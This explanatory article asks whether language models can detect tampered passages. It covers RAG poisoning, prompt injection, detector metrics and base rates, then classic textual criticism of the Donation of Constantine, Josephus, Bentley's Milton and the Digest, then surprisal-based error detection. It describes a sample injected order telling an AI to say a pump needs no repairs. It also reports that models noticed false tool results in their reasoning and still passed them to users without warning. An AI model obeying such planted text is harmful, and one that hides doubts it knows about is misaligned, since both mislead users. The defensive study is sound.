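# Can language models detect tampered passages in documents they are given?

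## What a tampered passage is and how detection is measured

A tampered passage is a stretch of text that someone other than the author added, changed or cut, without marking it, after the author had finished the document. Scribes copied ancient works by hand for centuries, and readers' notes, well-meant corrections and forgeries ended up in the text. Textual critics, who try to recover what an author wrote, call a passage that somebody else inserted an interpolation. They look for contradictions, anachronisms and breaks in style, and they compare copies. People now use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise contracts, answer questions from company files and act on the results of web searches, and somebody may have altered any of these texts before the model received it.

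### How documents reach a model

A language model writes its answer from its context, which is all the text it is given at that point, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents. It also draws on what it learned in training, but that rarely includes the contents of one company's files. The simplest way to add a document to the context is for the user to paste or upload it.

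In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages that match the question and places the best matches in the model's context, usually with an instruction to answer from them. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a small system of this kind that fetched three passages per question for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

An agent is a language model that calls tools over several steps to finish a task, and the output of every call goes back into its context. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave agents a web search, a program that runs code, and a second language model that summarised documents. The second model returned a five-sentence summary without the source text, so an agent relying on it could not examine the original wording.

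Each route gives different people a chance to alter the text. Anyone who handled a file before the user uploaded it could have changed it. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can insert or modify documents in a searchable collection but cannot change the model or the user's question. This assumption fits any collection that takes in web pages or community contributions. A poisoned document is one that someone plants or alters in such a collection so that a model will answer falsely. Fasolino considers a later point, between the search and the model, where an attacker might control a cache, edit the document store in place or rewrite passages as the software prepares them for display.

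Models can depend heavily on the passages they are given. Fasolino's model answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no passages at all. When it received three true but irrelevant passages and an instruction to answer only from them, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. When all three passages contained a falsehood, it failed to answer correctly 72.0% of the questions it had gotten right with clean passages, often because it declined to answer. These results come from one small model under a strict instruction, and a looser prompt might let the model use more of what it already knows.

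### One pump report, five edits

Suppose that a plant keeps a maintenance report on a pump, dated 2019. According to the report, technicians inspect the pump every three months, its pressure limit is 6 bar (a figure that appears in three places), and a worn seal has been replaced. Somebody later alters the report in one of five ways:

- (a) A new sentence contradicts the schedule: "The yearly inspection is enough for this pump."
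- (b) A new sentence cites a safety rule that the authorities passed in 2023.
- (c) A new paragraph praises the pump's manufacturer in the voice of an advertisement.
- (d) A new sentence gives an order: any AI that reads the report must tell the user that the pump needs no repairs.
- (e) The pressure limit changes from 6 to 8 bar wherever it occurs.

The first four leave internal evidence, meaning clues in the text itself, but finding them takes different abilities. To catch the contradiction, a reader has to connect two sentences that may be pages apart. A reader will suspect the 2023 rule only if they know when it was passed, or at least notice that 2023 is later than the report's date. The advertisement stands out from the prose around it. The order to an AI is an inserted instruction, or prompt injection, and it is odd because maintenance reports are not normally addressed to software.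 It is also dangerous in a way the others are not, because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, as *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains.

The new pressure limit is an in-place edit. It adds no sentence, the three figures still agree, and 8 bar is a believable limit for a pump, so only external evidence, such as another copy of the report or the manufacturer's data sheet, would reveal the change. If the editor had missed one of the three figures, the report would contradict itself. If he had written 800 bar, an engineer would have seen that the limit was implausible. In-place edits to public facts are easier to catch. One of Fasolino's edits moved the Eiffel Tower to Madrid, which a model can check against what it learned in training, but the limit of this particular pump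 probably isn't in any training set. Deleting a sentence is also tampering, and a careful deletion can leave just as little evidence in the text.

Giri and colleagues measured how much detection depends on the trace that tampering leaves. Their detector combined lists of suspicious phrases, automatic checks for contradiction and a measure of how much a document differs from its neighbours. In each run they altered about 15 documents from a set of general-knowledge questions. The detector caught all 15 inserted instructions, 8 of 15 added contradictions, 3 of 15 cases of subtle rewording and none of the in-place swaps of names and numbers. With so few items the rates are imprecise, and the order can change with the material. On a collection of 40 rules for secure programming, the same detector caught 7 of 12 in-place swaps, with 17 false alarms, and no contradictions. Swapping an identifier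 there made one rule conflict with others in the collection. Whether an in-place edit leaves a trace therefore depends on what else the detector has access to.

### Detection, localisation and reporting

Detection is deciding whether a document contains a tampered passage, localisation is pointing to the passage, and reporting is telling the user about it. A model could correctly decide that something is wrong with the pump report but point to the wrong paragraph, or find the right sentence but not mention it to the user.

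Research on forged document images routinely separates detection from localisation. The system in *From Sharp Eyes to Expert Mind* (2026) outputs a verdict on whether an image is authentic and, separately, draws boxes around the text it flags as altered. The researchers score the boxes by how much they overlap with the true region. For plain text, the equivalent is to count how many of the marked sentences were altered. When comparing results, it matters a good deal whether they were scored by document or by sentence. If the pump report has 200 sentences and one is false, a detector that flags the whole report is right about the document but leaves the user 200 sentences to check.

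Reporting needs its own test because models can detect a problem without reporting it. Yang and colleagues replaced correct tool results with false ones for 14 models. When the false search results were plausible, the models' final answers repeated the falsehood 68.0% of the time on average. In some cases, the models questioned the result in their written reasoning and even stated the correct value, but then gave the user the false one, rarely with a warning. Declining to answer is not a substitute for reporting either, because it does not tell the user that someone altered the text. In Fasolino's experiment, 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted falsehood also declined to commit, typically by quoting the false value and then calling the context insufficient.

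### Recall, precision and the base rate

Most detectors produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which an item is flagged. Recall is the share of tampered items that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate, so researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on the threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen tampered item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

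Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can mislead. In tests by Giri and colleagues, about 15% of items were poisoned, so a program that labeled every item clean would have scored about 85%. Their detector scored 91% on a mixture of edits but missed 60% of the poisoned items.

Precision depends on something that recall, the false positive rate and AUROC all leave out: the base rate, or how common tampering is among the items the detector checks. With base rate *p*, recall *R* and false positive rate *F*,

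precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

Take a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and run it on 100,000 passages of which one in 1,000 is tampered. It flags 90 of the 100 tampered passages. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is 4,995. Of 5,085 flags, 90 are correct, or about 2 in 100. The same detector looks excellent on a test set where half the items are tampered:

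| Share of passages tampered | Correct flags per 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95 |
| 1 in 10 | 67 |
| 1 in 100 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 |

If one passage in 1,000 is tampered with and recall stays at 90%, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half the flags to be correct.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the warning about base rates to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting computer intrusions, and finds that the field still has no clear idea of how low a false alarm rate needs to be. Test sets also remain far from real conditions. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of programs that look for compromised or misbehaving agents in records of their activity. In the test sets that contained normal items as well, attacks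 or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. One detector they built had an AUROC of 0.879, which sounds respectable, but at a 2% attack rate it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall for rare events, but warns that these are also misleading if the test set contains too many attacks.

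Nobody knows the base rate for tampered passages in general, but one study gives a minimum for inserted instructions on the web. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for nearly 4,000 known phrasings, reviewed the matches, and confirmed instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, roughly one in 124,000. This rate is a minimum because the search would have missed unfamiliar phrasings. At that rate, the detector in the table would raise about 6,900 flags for each correct one. The rate could be very different for a company's internal files or for a page that somebody has a motive to alter.

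Detection scores also depend on which clean items a test includes. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested classifiers that screen text for inserted instructions. On ordinary test items, one classifier scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, but it flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to provoke false alarms, so that rate doesn't predict the rate in everyday use. Still, real documents contain plenty of innocent oddities that could look like tampering. For example, a genuine maintenance report might give two inspection intervals because the plant has two pumps.

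A detector with low precision can still be useful. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, describe a service that scored Wikipedia edits for the volunteers who patrol the site. At one setting, its English-language model caught 75% of damaging edits and let volunteers skip 89% of all edits, though only 23% of its flags were correct. That precision is acceptable when a person glances at each flag, but too low when software blocks the document automatically. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against faked audio and video, suggests checking only at high-stakes moments, because attacks make up a larger share of the inputs then. A system might therefore check the pump report when an agent is about to change a pressure setting, rather than every time a search returns it.

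### Honest mistakes and deliberate edits

A technician who typed 8 instead of 6 in 2019 and copied the figure through the report would have produced the same text as the saboteur who changed it later. The other edits could also have innocent explanations. The report's author may have added the 2023 rule during an update and forgotten to change the date, or pasted in a paragraph from the manufacturer's brochure. Even an instruction addressed to AI systems may be the author's own. In the part of their sample that came from a general web crawl, Khodayari and colleagues attributed 80.6% of such instructions to the sites' own operators, 17.6% to third parties such as people posting job advertisements, and 1.8% to users' comments. Most of those instructions are not tampering under the definition used here, even if they do harm.

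Researchers usually know which test passages are tampered because they altered them on purpose. Finding those passages shows that a detector can do anomaly detection, which means spotting text that is false or out of place, but not that it can tell malice from error. *Anchor-ECC* (2026), for example, checks whether anyone has edited text that a model generated with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Its test edits had six motives, three of them benign, such as polishing the grammar, and three malicious, such as distorting a claim or faking a source. The same check flags the edited block regardless of the motive.

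Wikipedia's patrollers wanted to separate honest mistakes from vandalism, because a newcomer's mistake calls for a kind reply and vandalism does not. Halfaker and Geiger's team asked volunteers to label edits for both good faith and damage, and trained a separate model on each set of labels. Wikimedia's engineers have since offered newer models called Revert Risk as a replacement for both, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop*. Unlike a model reading the pump report, the Wikipedia models had the text before and after a known edit, as well as information about who made it. In one example, marking the editor as unregistered raised the damage model's estimate that the edit was damaging from 6.1% to 8.8%, even though the edit itself was the same.

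## How textual critics recognise an interpolation

Many interpolations in old manuscripts were honest mistakes. When a scribe skipped a line, he or a corrector wrote the missing words in the margin, where readers also wrote comments. The next scribe had to guess which notes belonged to the work, and a cautious one copied them all into the text. This is probably how a sentence about three witnesses in heaven, the Father, the Word and the Holy Ghost, entered the First Letter of John. It seems to have started as a comment in Latin copies, and no Greek manuscript from before the fourteenth century has it in the main text.

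Scribes also harmonised texts, making one passage agree with another. Luke's Gospel has a shorter Lord's Prayer than Matthew's, and scribes who knew Matthew's version by heart added the missing phrases to Luke, perhaps without noticing. Other additions were frauds. In the fourth century somebody expanded the letters of Ignatius of Antioch, a bishop martyred some two hundred years earlier, and so made him appear to support later theology.

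To decide whether a passage belongs, critics first look at the external evidence: which copies contain it, how old they are, where scribes made them, and whether other authors quote it. Counting copies is not enough, because they may not be independent. Suppose ten copies of a work survive and nine share the same strange mistake. The nine probably descend from one lost copy that contained it. If a doubtful sentence appears in those nine but not in the tenth, the nine therefore count as only one source in its favour. Critics use shared mistakes to draw a family tree of the copies, called a stemma, though the tree becomes unreliable if scribes combined text from two copies.

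To weigh the internal evidence, critics ask what the author would have written and how a scribe or forger would have changed it. Their answers can favour a later manuscript over an older one, since an old manuscript may contain an even older interpolation and a late one may descend from a very good copy. Editors therefore look for the version that best explains how all the others came about.

### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

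The Donation of Constantine is a charter in which the newly baptised Roman emperor Constantine gives Pope Sylvester I supremacy over all churches and control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. At least ten popes cited it. Lorenzo Valla, an Italian scholar of Latin, attacked it in 1440 while he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was in conflict with the pope over Italian territory. Christopher Coleman translated and annotated the attack in *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922). Valla wrote the attack as a courtroom speech. Anyone can check its arguments without trusting his motives, though some readers have dismissed it as propaganda for Alfonso, as Pugliese (1991) notes in *The Power of the Text in Humanist Culture*.

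Valla opened with invented speeches in which Constantine's sons, the Senate and Sylvester explain why no emperor would give away half his empire and why no good pope would take it. This is the weakest part of his case, because rulers do sometimes act out of character. Roger Pearse, who says he is not a scholar, reviewed each argument in *The Donation of Constantine and the critique of Lorenzo Valla* (2001) and called this one an appeal to general probability, and somewhat subjective.

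Valla then asked who had ever seen Sylvester govern the West. The historian Eutropius, who lived under Constantine's family and marched with one of its emperors, never mentions the gift. Valla owned gold coins with Latin inscriptions struck for Constantine and his successors, but nobody had ever reported a coin struck for a pope who ruled Rome in that period. An argument from silence depends on how strongly we should expect evidence, and here there is excellent reason to expect it, because a change of government across half the empire would have left traces in histories, coins and laws that different people produced independently. Pearse accepts the argument because the coins support the historians. But it shows only that no transfer of power took place, not that the charter was forged, since a real charter that nobody carried out could also have left no trace in these sources.

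Valla weakened part of this case by trusting a forgery. To show that Constantine had made his gifts to the Church before Sylvester's time, he quoted a letter attributed to Sylvester's predecessor, Melchiades. Coleman's notes call the letter as obvious a forgery as the Donation. Valla also argued that Constantine had been a Christian since boyhood, apparently unaware of a biography by the bishop Eusebius of Caesarea, in which the emperor converts as an adult during a military campaign.

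**The addition to Gratian's Decretum.** Most lawyers knew the Donation of Constantine from the Decretum, a collection of church law that Gratian compiled in the twelfth century. Valla argued that the oldest copies of the Decretum lacked the chapter containing the charter, that the chapter interrupted the discussion, and that other passages in the collection contradicted it. Scholars accept that Gratian did not include it. In the manuscripts the chapter has the heading "palea", a word whose meaning here is uncertain. According to Coleman, most of the chapters with this heading were probably early marginal notes that later scribes copied into the text. The charter is therefore an interpolation in the Decretum, but as Pearse points out, that doesn't make it a forgery, since somebody could have added a genuine charter in the same way.

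Valla also argued from the chapter's heading, which gives the *Acts of Sylvester*, a popular life of the pope, as the charter's source. Churches read the *Acts* aloud every year on Sylvester's feast day, and none of the many copies Valla had seen contained the grant.

The charter lists "satraps" among Constantine's great men, ahead of the Senate. Satraps were governors in Persia, and Valla could not remember a single Roman one. The historian Wolfram Brandes supports him in an appendix to Fried's *Donation of Constantine and Constitutum Constantini* (2007). Brandes found that the Roman Empire had no satraps up to the end of the tenth century, apart from some minor rulers in Armenia whose office the emperor Justinian abolished in 536. The word occurs three times in the full charter, so it is hard to believe that it is a copying error, as Pearse suggests a defender could claim.

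Scholars agree less about how the word "satraps" got into the charter. Coleman followed an older view that the word came into use for high officials at Rome in the mid-eighth century, and took this as a clue that the forger worked there. Brandes found only two Roman examples from that period, both about officials of the Lombards, a Germanic people who were usually the popes' enemies. He doubts that a papal clerk would have given Constantine such officials. Historians can therefore use the word to rule out Constantine's secretaries as the source of the charter, but not to identify the forger.

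The charter gives the pope rule over four other great churches, including the one at Constantinople. Later, Constantine says he intends to build a city in his own name in the "province" of Byzantium. Valla asked how the emperor could rank the church of a city he had not yet built or named. The historian Imre Boba replies, in *The Donatio Constantini and Valla's Oratio Confronted* (1990), that the charter never calls the church "patriarchal", though Valla does, and that the city had its name by 330 at the latest. This reply fails because the charter describes the city as still only planned. The date at the end of the charter does not help either, because it names two consuls who never held office together. The contradiction over Constantinople is probably Valla's best internal argument, because a reader can find it without knowing any Roman history.

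**The clergy as consuls.** Constantine also makes the Roman clergy "patricians and consuls". Two consuls held office at a time in Constantine's day, and Valla asked whether hundreds of church servants would now command armies. Pearse considers this error too gross to explain away. Coleman notes that centuries later "consul" had become the name of a social class at Rome. The forger presumably used the word as he knew it.

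Valla complained that the emperor says both "we decree" and "we have decreed", and that he "has granted" estates which he is supposed to be granting now. These shifts in tense prove little, because a ruler can confirm an earlier decision. The general complaint that the Latin is too crude for an imperial office is stronger evidence, but Pearse considers it only suggestive.

Some of the alleged blunders are better evidence than Valla realised. He mocked the forger for writing *seu*, "or", where the sense required "and", but *seu* often meant "and" in eighth-century Latin, so the usage helps to date the forger. Valla also could not work out what "banna" were, but the best manuscripts have *banda*, an eighth-century word for flags.

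Valla's copy caused other mistakes besides his trouble with "banna". In that copy the people who approve the gift are already "subject to the government of the Roman church", and he asked scornfully how they could decree their own subjection. Boba shows that the oldest manuscripts have them subject to the glory of Constantine's own rule, so Valla was ridiculing a later scribe's wording. Boba also argues that most of the charter, read in its oldest text, is plausible for the fourth century. Few historians agree with him, and even a better copy still contains the satraps and the unbuilt city. Delph (1996), in *Valla Grammaticus, Agostino Steuco, and the Donation of Constantine*, describes a sixteenth-century defender of the Church who had already questioned Valla's learning and method.

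According to Fried, nobody seriously defends the charter as genuine now, and scholars instead dispute where and when it was forged. They usually place the forger in Rome around the 750s or 760s, because the wording resembles letters of Pope Paul I. Fried places him in the Frankish kingdom in the 830s, partly because the charter's name for the papal palace and one of Constantine's titles seem to have come into use only in the ninth century. He argues that anybody with a little talent for style and access to a collection of papal letters could have imitated the Roman wording. If he is right, generations of scholars misdated the charter because they relied on an imitated style.

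### The passage on Jesus in Josephus

A false paragraph inside a genuine book is harder to judge than a complete forgery like the Donation, because the author did write everything around it. The Jewish historian Josephus finished his *Antiquities* in 93 or 94 CE, and its eighteenth book contains a short paragraph on Jesus that scholars call the Testimonium Flavianum. The paragraph calls Jesus "a wise man, if indeed one ought to call him a man", a worker of wonders and a teacher who won over many Jews and Gentiles, and states that "This one was the Christ." It also says that Pilate had him crucified, that he appeared to his followers alive on the third day, and that the "tribe of Christians" still exists.

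Josephus was not a Christian, so these statements are surprising coming from him. Scholars explain them in three main ways. Some think he wrote the whole paragraph and meant it less warmly than it sounds. Others, following the biblical scholar John Meier, remove the three most Christian statements (the doubt about calling Jesus a man, the claim that he was the Christ, and the resurrection) and accept the rest as genuine. In *A Eusebian Reading of the Testimonium Flavianum*, Ken Olson argues that Eusebius, the fourth-century bishop who wrote the biography of Constantine that Valla missed, either composed the paragraph or rewrote it so thoroughly that nobody can recover an original.

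Olson's case starts with vocabulary. The Greek for "maker of miraculous works" contains a noun that Josephus otherwise uses only for poets. Outside this paragraph, no surviving Greek author before Eusebius uses the full phrase, while Eusebius uses it ten times. "Teacher of human beings" is also typical of Eusebius, but Josephus uses a comparable construction only once.

T. C. Schmidt reaches the opposite conclusion in his book *Josephus and Jesus*, which defends the paragraph as the work of Josephus, according to the publisher's summary in PaleoJudaica's *Schmidt, Josephus and Jesus (OUP, open access)* (2025). He too relies partly on language, and a favourable review from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, reports that he used stylometry, the statistical comparison of an author's vocabulary and syntax. Careful scholars can disagree because the paragraph has only about ninety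 Greek words, and almost any passage that short contains something unusual for its author. Eusebius also quoted the paragraph in three of his books and may have picked up a phrase from it, though borrowing explains one shared phrase better than the several Olson found.

Critics disagree just as much about the surrounding text. Just before the paragraph, Pilate's soldiers club a crowd of protesters. Just after it, Josephus begins a new story by saying that "another" calamity upset the Jews. The word "another" follows naturally from the clubbing but is awkward after the praise of Jesus, so many critics conclude that somebody inserted the paragraph. Schmidt uses the setting to argue that the paragraph is authentic. In a passage quoted by the critical blog Vridar, he finds it unlikely that a Christian scribe would have placed Jesus among stories of uproar and wrongdoing. Neither inference is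 strong, because ancient authors had no footnotes and often digressed, and an interpolator who wanted Jesus in the book had to put him in the account of Pilate.

Olson thinks the paragraph fits more naturally in the work of Eusebius, who was answering the pagan philosopher Porphyry. Porphyry granted that Jesus was wise but denied that he was divine. The paragraph calls Jesus a wise man, asks whether "man" is enough, gives three reasons to doubt that it is, and concludes that he was the Christ. That is very close to the argument Eusebius was making in the same book, and here it comes from a Jewish witness. Olson's reading also creates a difficulty for Meier, who cuts "This one was the Christ" as an interruption. If Olson is right, that sentence is the conclusion of the argument, and the supposedly neutral remainder gives the reasons for it.

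Comparing manuscripts normally helps critics identify an insertion, but it may not here. All the Greek manuscripts of this part of the *Antiquities* contain the paragraph, and the oldest dates from about the eleventh century, some seven hundred years after Eusebius. If somebody inserted the paragraph in the fourth century or earlier, every surviving manuscript could descend from the altered copy.

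The better outside evidence comes from people who read Josephus early. In the third century the Christian scholar Origen, who knew the *Antiquities*, wrote that Josephus did not accept Jesus as the Christ. He would hardly have written this if his copy had said "This one was the Christ". Some translations are also more guarded than the Greek. According to The Gospel Coalition's review, the Latin has "was believed to be" the Christ and the Syriac "was thought to be", and a Christian translator had no obvious reason to weaken the claim. The Latin version dates from the 390s. The Syriac wording survives in a twelfth-century chronicle but may go back to a much older translation.

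These witnesses make it likely that a Christian changed at least the sentence about the Christ, but they don't establish who wrote the rest. In *John the Baptist, Jesus, and Other New Testament Figures in Josephus' Writings*, Nir considers the paragraph the most suspect of Josephus's three on New Testament figures, but declines to take a decisive stand on any of the three.

### The harder reading and the shorter reading

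If the copies disagree, an editor has to choose between their "readings", the wording each copy has at a given place. Two old rules of thumb guide the choice.

The first rule is to prefer the harder reading. Scribes tended to smooth out what puzzled them, so when manuscripts differ, the more difficult wording is more likely to be the earlier one. The German scholar Johann Albrecht Bengel formulated the rule in the eighteenth century. At the start of Mark's Gospel, some early manuscripts introduce a quotation with "in Isaiah the prophet", although its first part comes from Malachi. Many later manuscripts have "in the prophets", which is correct. Editors print "Isaiah" because a scribe is more likely to have corrected the error than to have introduced it.

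The obvious objection is that the hardest reading of all is nonsense, and scribes produced plenty of nonsense by accident. In Acts 12:25 some of the oldest manuscripts have Barnabas and Saul returning "to" Jerusalem when the story has already placed them there. Others have "from". "To" is certainly harder, but it could be the author's own awkward phrase or a copyist's slip, and the rule cannot tell an editor which. Most critics therefore apply it only to a reading that looks wrong at first and makes sense on reflection. This brings back the personal judgement that the rule was supposed to limit. (Slips that produce an improbable word are also what computer programs for finding copying errors look for.)

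The second rule is to prefer the shorter reading, on the theory that scribes were more inclined to add text than to leave it out. For example, scribes might well have lengthened the Lord's Prayer in Luke to match Matthew's version, but it is hard to explain why they would have shortened it.

But scribes also lost text by accident. If two nearby lines ended in the same word, a scribe could copy the first, look back at the second by mistake, and omit everything between them. Johann Jakob Griesbach, who put the preference for the shorter reading first in his list of rules in 1796, made exceptions for such cases. James Royse examined the scribes' own errors in six early papyri of the New Testament and reported in 2008 that the scribes had left words out more often than they had added them, so for early copies, at least, it may be better to prefer the longer reading.

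The rules of preferring the shorter reading and preferring the more difficult one are both based on the habits of copyists who meant no harm. If a censor deleted a sentence, an editor who followed the first rule would choose the censored version. A forger who knows that critics prefer difficult readings can write one deliberately.

### Bentley's Paradise Lost

Richard Bentley was probably the best classical scholar of his age, and he had made his name by exposing a forgery. In the 1690s he showed that letters attributed to Phalaris, a Sicilian ruler of the sixth century BC, mentioned towns founded long after his death and were written in the wrong dialect of Greek. In 1732 he examined John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, then only 65 years old, just as closely.

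Milton was blind when he composed *Paradise Lost* and had to dictate it. Bentley proposed that the assistants who took it down had misheard words, and that a friend who oversaw the printing had inserted lines of his own. Bentley printed more than 800 corrections in the margins of his edition and bracketed whole passages as the friend's additions.

Bentley's objections to Milton's text were of the same kind as those he had used successfully against the letters of Phalaris. In Milton's hell the flames give "no light, but rather darkness visible". Bentley considered this a flat contradiction, because Satan sees "sights of woe" by this darkness in the next line, and he suggested "a transpicuous gloom" instead. At the end of the poem Adam and Eve leave Eden "with wandering steps and slow" and take "their solitary way". Bentley objected that they could not be wandering if Providence was guiding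 them, so he gave them "social steps" and heavenly comfort. These expressions are strained, as Bentley noticed, but he wrongly assumed that Milton could not have intended them to be.

Unlike most of the authors Bentley edited, Milton left outside evidence. Two editions appeared in his lifetime, in 1667 and 1674. For the second, he divided the ten books into twelve and added a few lines to join them, but left the supposed insertions in place. His nephew Edward Phillips recalled checking the poem in small batches as the assistants wrote it down. The printer's manuscript of the first book also survives, with corrections in several hands. It has "darkness visible", which rules out a mishearing in the place where Bentley was most confident, though it is no evidence for the text of the other eleven books. No evidence for the meddling friend has ever been found, and Samuel Johnson later wondered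 whether Bentley himself had believed in him. Zachary Pearce, a clergyman, began publishing a reply to Bentley within the year, defending the text passage by passage.

### The hunt through Justinian's Digest

The scholars who searched Justinian's Digest for interpolations were looking for the work of people who certainly existed, unlike the interpolator Bentley invented. In 530 the emperor Justinian ordered a commission under his minister Tribonian to condense the writings of the Roman jurists, most of whom had lived three or more centuries earlier. In three years the commissioners cut these writings from three million lines, by Justinian's count, to 150,000. They kept each jurist's name at the head of his excerpts. But Justinian had told them to remove whatever was obsolete or contradictory and to change the wording where necessary, and he stated afterwards that they had made many important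 changes. Anyone who wants to know what the law was in 200 AD therefore has good reason to suspect the text.

From the 1880s scholars, especially in Germany and Italy, tried to separate the layers. Otto Gradenwitz collected words and constructions that seemed typical of Justinian's time. Gerhard Beseler and others then condemned many passages for late vocabulary, clumsy grammar, loose reasoning, or appeals to fairness and humanity that they thought a classical jurist would not have made. A multi-volume index of suspected interpolations began to appear in 1929.

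Critics had little to compare the Digest against, because most of what survives of the classical jurists survives in the Digest itself. A critic who assumed that the jurists wrote pure Latin and never argued badly would strike out each passage that showed otherwise, and the passages that remained would then confirm his assumption.

A few legal texts survived independently of the Digest, so scholars could check it against them. In 1816 a scholar found the *Institutes* of the jurist Gaius in Verona, under a later text on reused parchment. A collection of legal extracts, the Vatican Fragments, was found a few years later. Where these texts overlap with the Digest, scholars can see what the commissioners changed. For example, the commissioners replaced an old ceremony for transferring property with simple delivery, because the ceremony no longer existed. Many of the differences are cuts and updates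 of this sort, and the commissioners wrote much less new text of their own than the interpolation hunters had supposed.

Some critics then suspected that the Verona text of Gaius was itself full of later additions. In 1927 scholars published fragments of the *Institutes* on a papyrus from Egypt, copied within about a century of Gaius's lifetime. The fragments' wording was close to that of the Verona manuscript.

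Another test compared the jurists across the whole Digest. In a 1982 book on the jurist Ulpian, Tony Honoré pointed to many phrases that are common in Ulpian's excerpts and rare in everyone else's. If the commissioners had written these phrases, they should appear across all the jurists, because the same commissioners edited them all. The commissioners also had only three years, which left little time for rewriting on the scale that the interpolation hunters imagined. By 1972 Max Kaser, a leading historian of Roman law, was arguing that scholars should take a passage as genuine in substance unless they had a specific reason to doubt it. Scholars had become less suspicious, but they had not disproved the earlier accusations. The independent texts cover only a small part of the Digest, and for the rest nobody can say exactly how many of the accusations were right.

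### What a critic needs

All of this work depends on knowing who is supposed to have written the text and when. The word "satraps" is suspicious in a charter attributed to Constantine but would be unremarkable in an eighth-century letter about the Lombards. A critic also needs enough undisputed writing by the same author, or at least from the same period, to know what is normal. Olson can count how often Josephus uses a noun because long works by Josephus survive. Nobody could do the same for the technician who wrote the 2019 pump report unless the plant had kept his other reports.

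A critic needs to know the language as people used it when the text was written. Valla's superb classical Latin led him to read *seu* as a blunder. Bentley understood "darkness visible" but wanted Milton to be more consistent than he was. Scholars looking for interpolations in the Digest held the jurists to a standard of Latin that the jurists may not have met.

Other copies of a text can help critics detect an alteration only if they descend from a version that predates it. The early manuscripts of the Decretum do, as does the printer's manuscript of the first book of *Paradise Lost*, but the Greek manuscripts of Josephus may all descend from a version that was already altered. Critics have argued since the sixteenth century about who wrote one paragraph of Josephus, and they still disagree despite having concordances, dictionaries and libraries of parallel texts.

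## Scoring how improbable each word is

Ken Olson suspected the paragraph on Jesus partly because it uses words in ways that Josephus hardly ever does. A language model can apply a cruder version of this test to every word of a text, because models learn by estimating which words are likely in a given context. The models behind chatbots learn to predict the next word from the words before it. BERT, an older kind of model still common in work on ancient languages, learns to fill in blanks. The training program hides about 15% of a text, and the model estimates the missing words from the words on both sides. Both kinds give a probability to every entry in their vocabulary, so anyone can look up the probability of the word on the page. The negative logarithm of that probability is the word's surprisal. With natural logarithms, a word with a probability of 1 in 2 has a surprisal of 0.7, and one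 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprisal of 6.9.

High surprisal alone is a poor sign of tampering, since names, technical terms and original phrasing are all improbable. In *Logion*, Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023) therefore also checked whether a similar-looking word would fit the same place much better. Logion is a Princeton project that builds models for editors of Greek texts.

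### The chance-confidence ratio

For a word *w* in its context,

chance-confidence ratio = max *p*(*w′* | context) / *p*(*w* | context),

where *w′* stands for any word that differs from *w* by no more than a set number of letters, often just one. The denominator, called the chance, is the probability of the word on the page. The numerator, called the confidence, is the probability of the best similar-looking word. A high ratio makes the word on the page suspicious. (The 2023 paper divides the other way round, so there a low number is suspicious.) The limit on letters reflects how scribes go wrong, since they often confuse words that look or sound alike.

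Logion's tests use the writings of Michael Psellos, an eleventh-century Byzantine scholar who left about a million words. *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek* (Brooks, Haubold and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from his comments on the path of the sun, which "is not deprived of going down to the south". Greek can turn "going down" into a noun by putting an article in front of it. The verb for "deprive" requires that noun to be in the genitive, the case that corresponds to "of" in English, so the article should be *tou*, but the text has *to*. To score it, the program hides the article and looks up the model's probabilities for the gap. If the model gave *tou* 60% and *to* 0.5% (invented figures), the ratio between them would be 120.

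Johannes Haubold, the philologist on the team, agreed that *to* was an error. He found a letter in which Psellos uses the same verb with *tou*, and then checked the only manuscript. In the line above, directly over the wrong *to*, the scribe had written *tou* where *to* belongs, so he had probably confused the two similar words. The detector had flagged only one of the two errors.

The ratio is the factor by which the best small change to a word would raise the probability of the whole sentence. A sentence's probability is the probability of the context multiplied by the probability of the word given that context. If an editor changes only that word, the context stays the same, so its probability cancels out when one version's probability is divided by the other's. This reasoning assumes that the model's estimates for different words fit together into a single distribution over sentences,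 and Cowen-Breen and colleagues know of no guarantee that BERT's do.

To test the ratio, they altered one word in each of 615 passages, which averaged 230 words. They changed letters at random until the result was another word that Psellos used at least ten times, so a spelling check would have caught none of the errors. The altered word had the most suspicious ratio in its passage 90.5% of the time. When they ranked words by low probability alone, it came first only 59.7% of the time.

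### Training a model to spot replacements

Brooks and colleagues also tried a method that needs no rival word. It uses ELECTRA, which trains two models together. The generator replaces some words of a genuine text with its own predictions, and the discriminator estimates whether each word is original or a replacement. The researchers then discarded the generator, ran the discriminator on real manuscripts, and used its estimate for each word as the error score.

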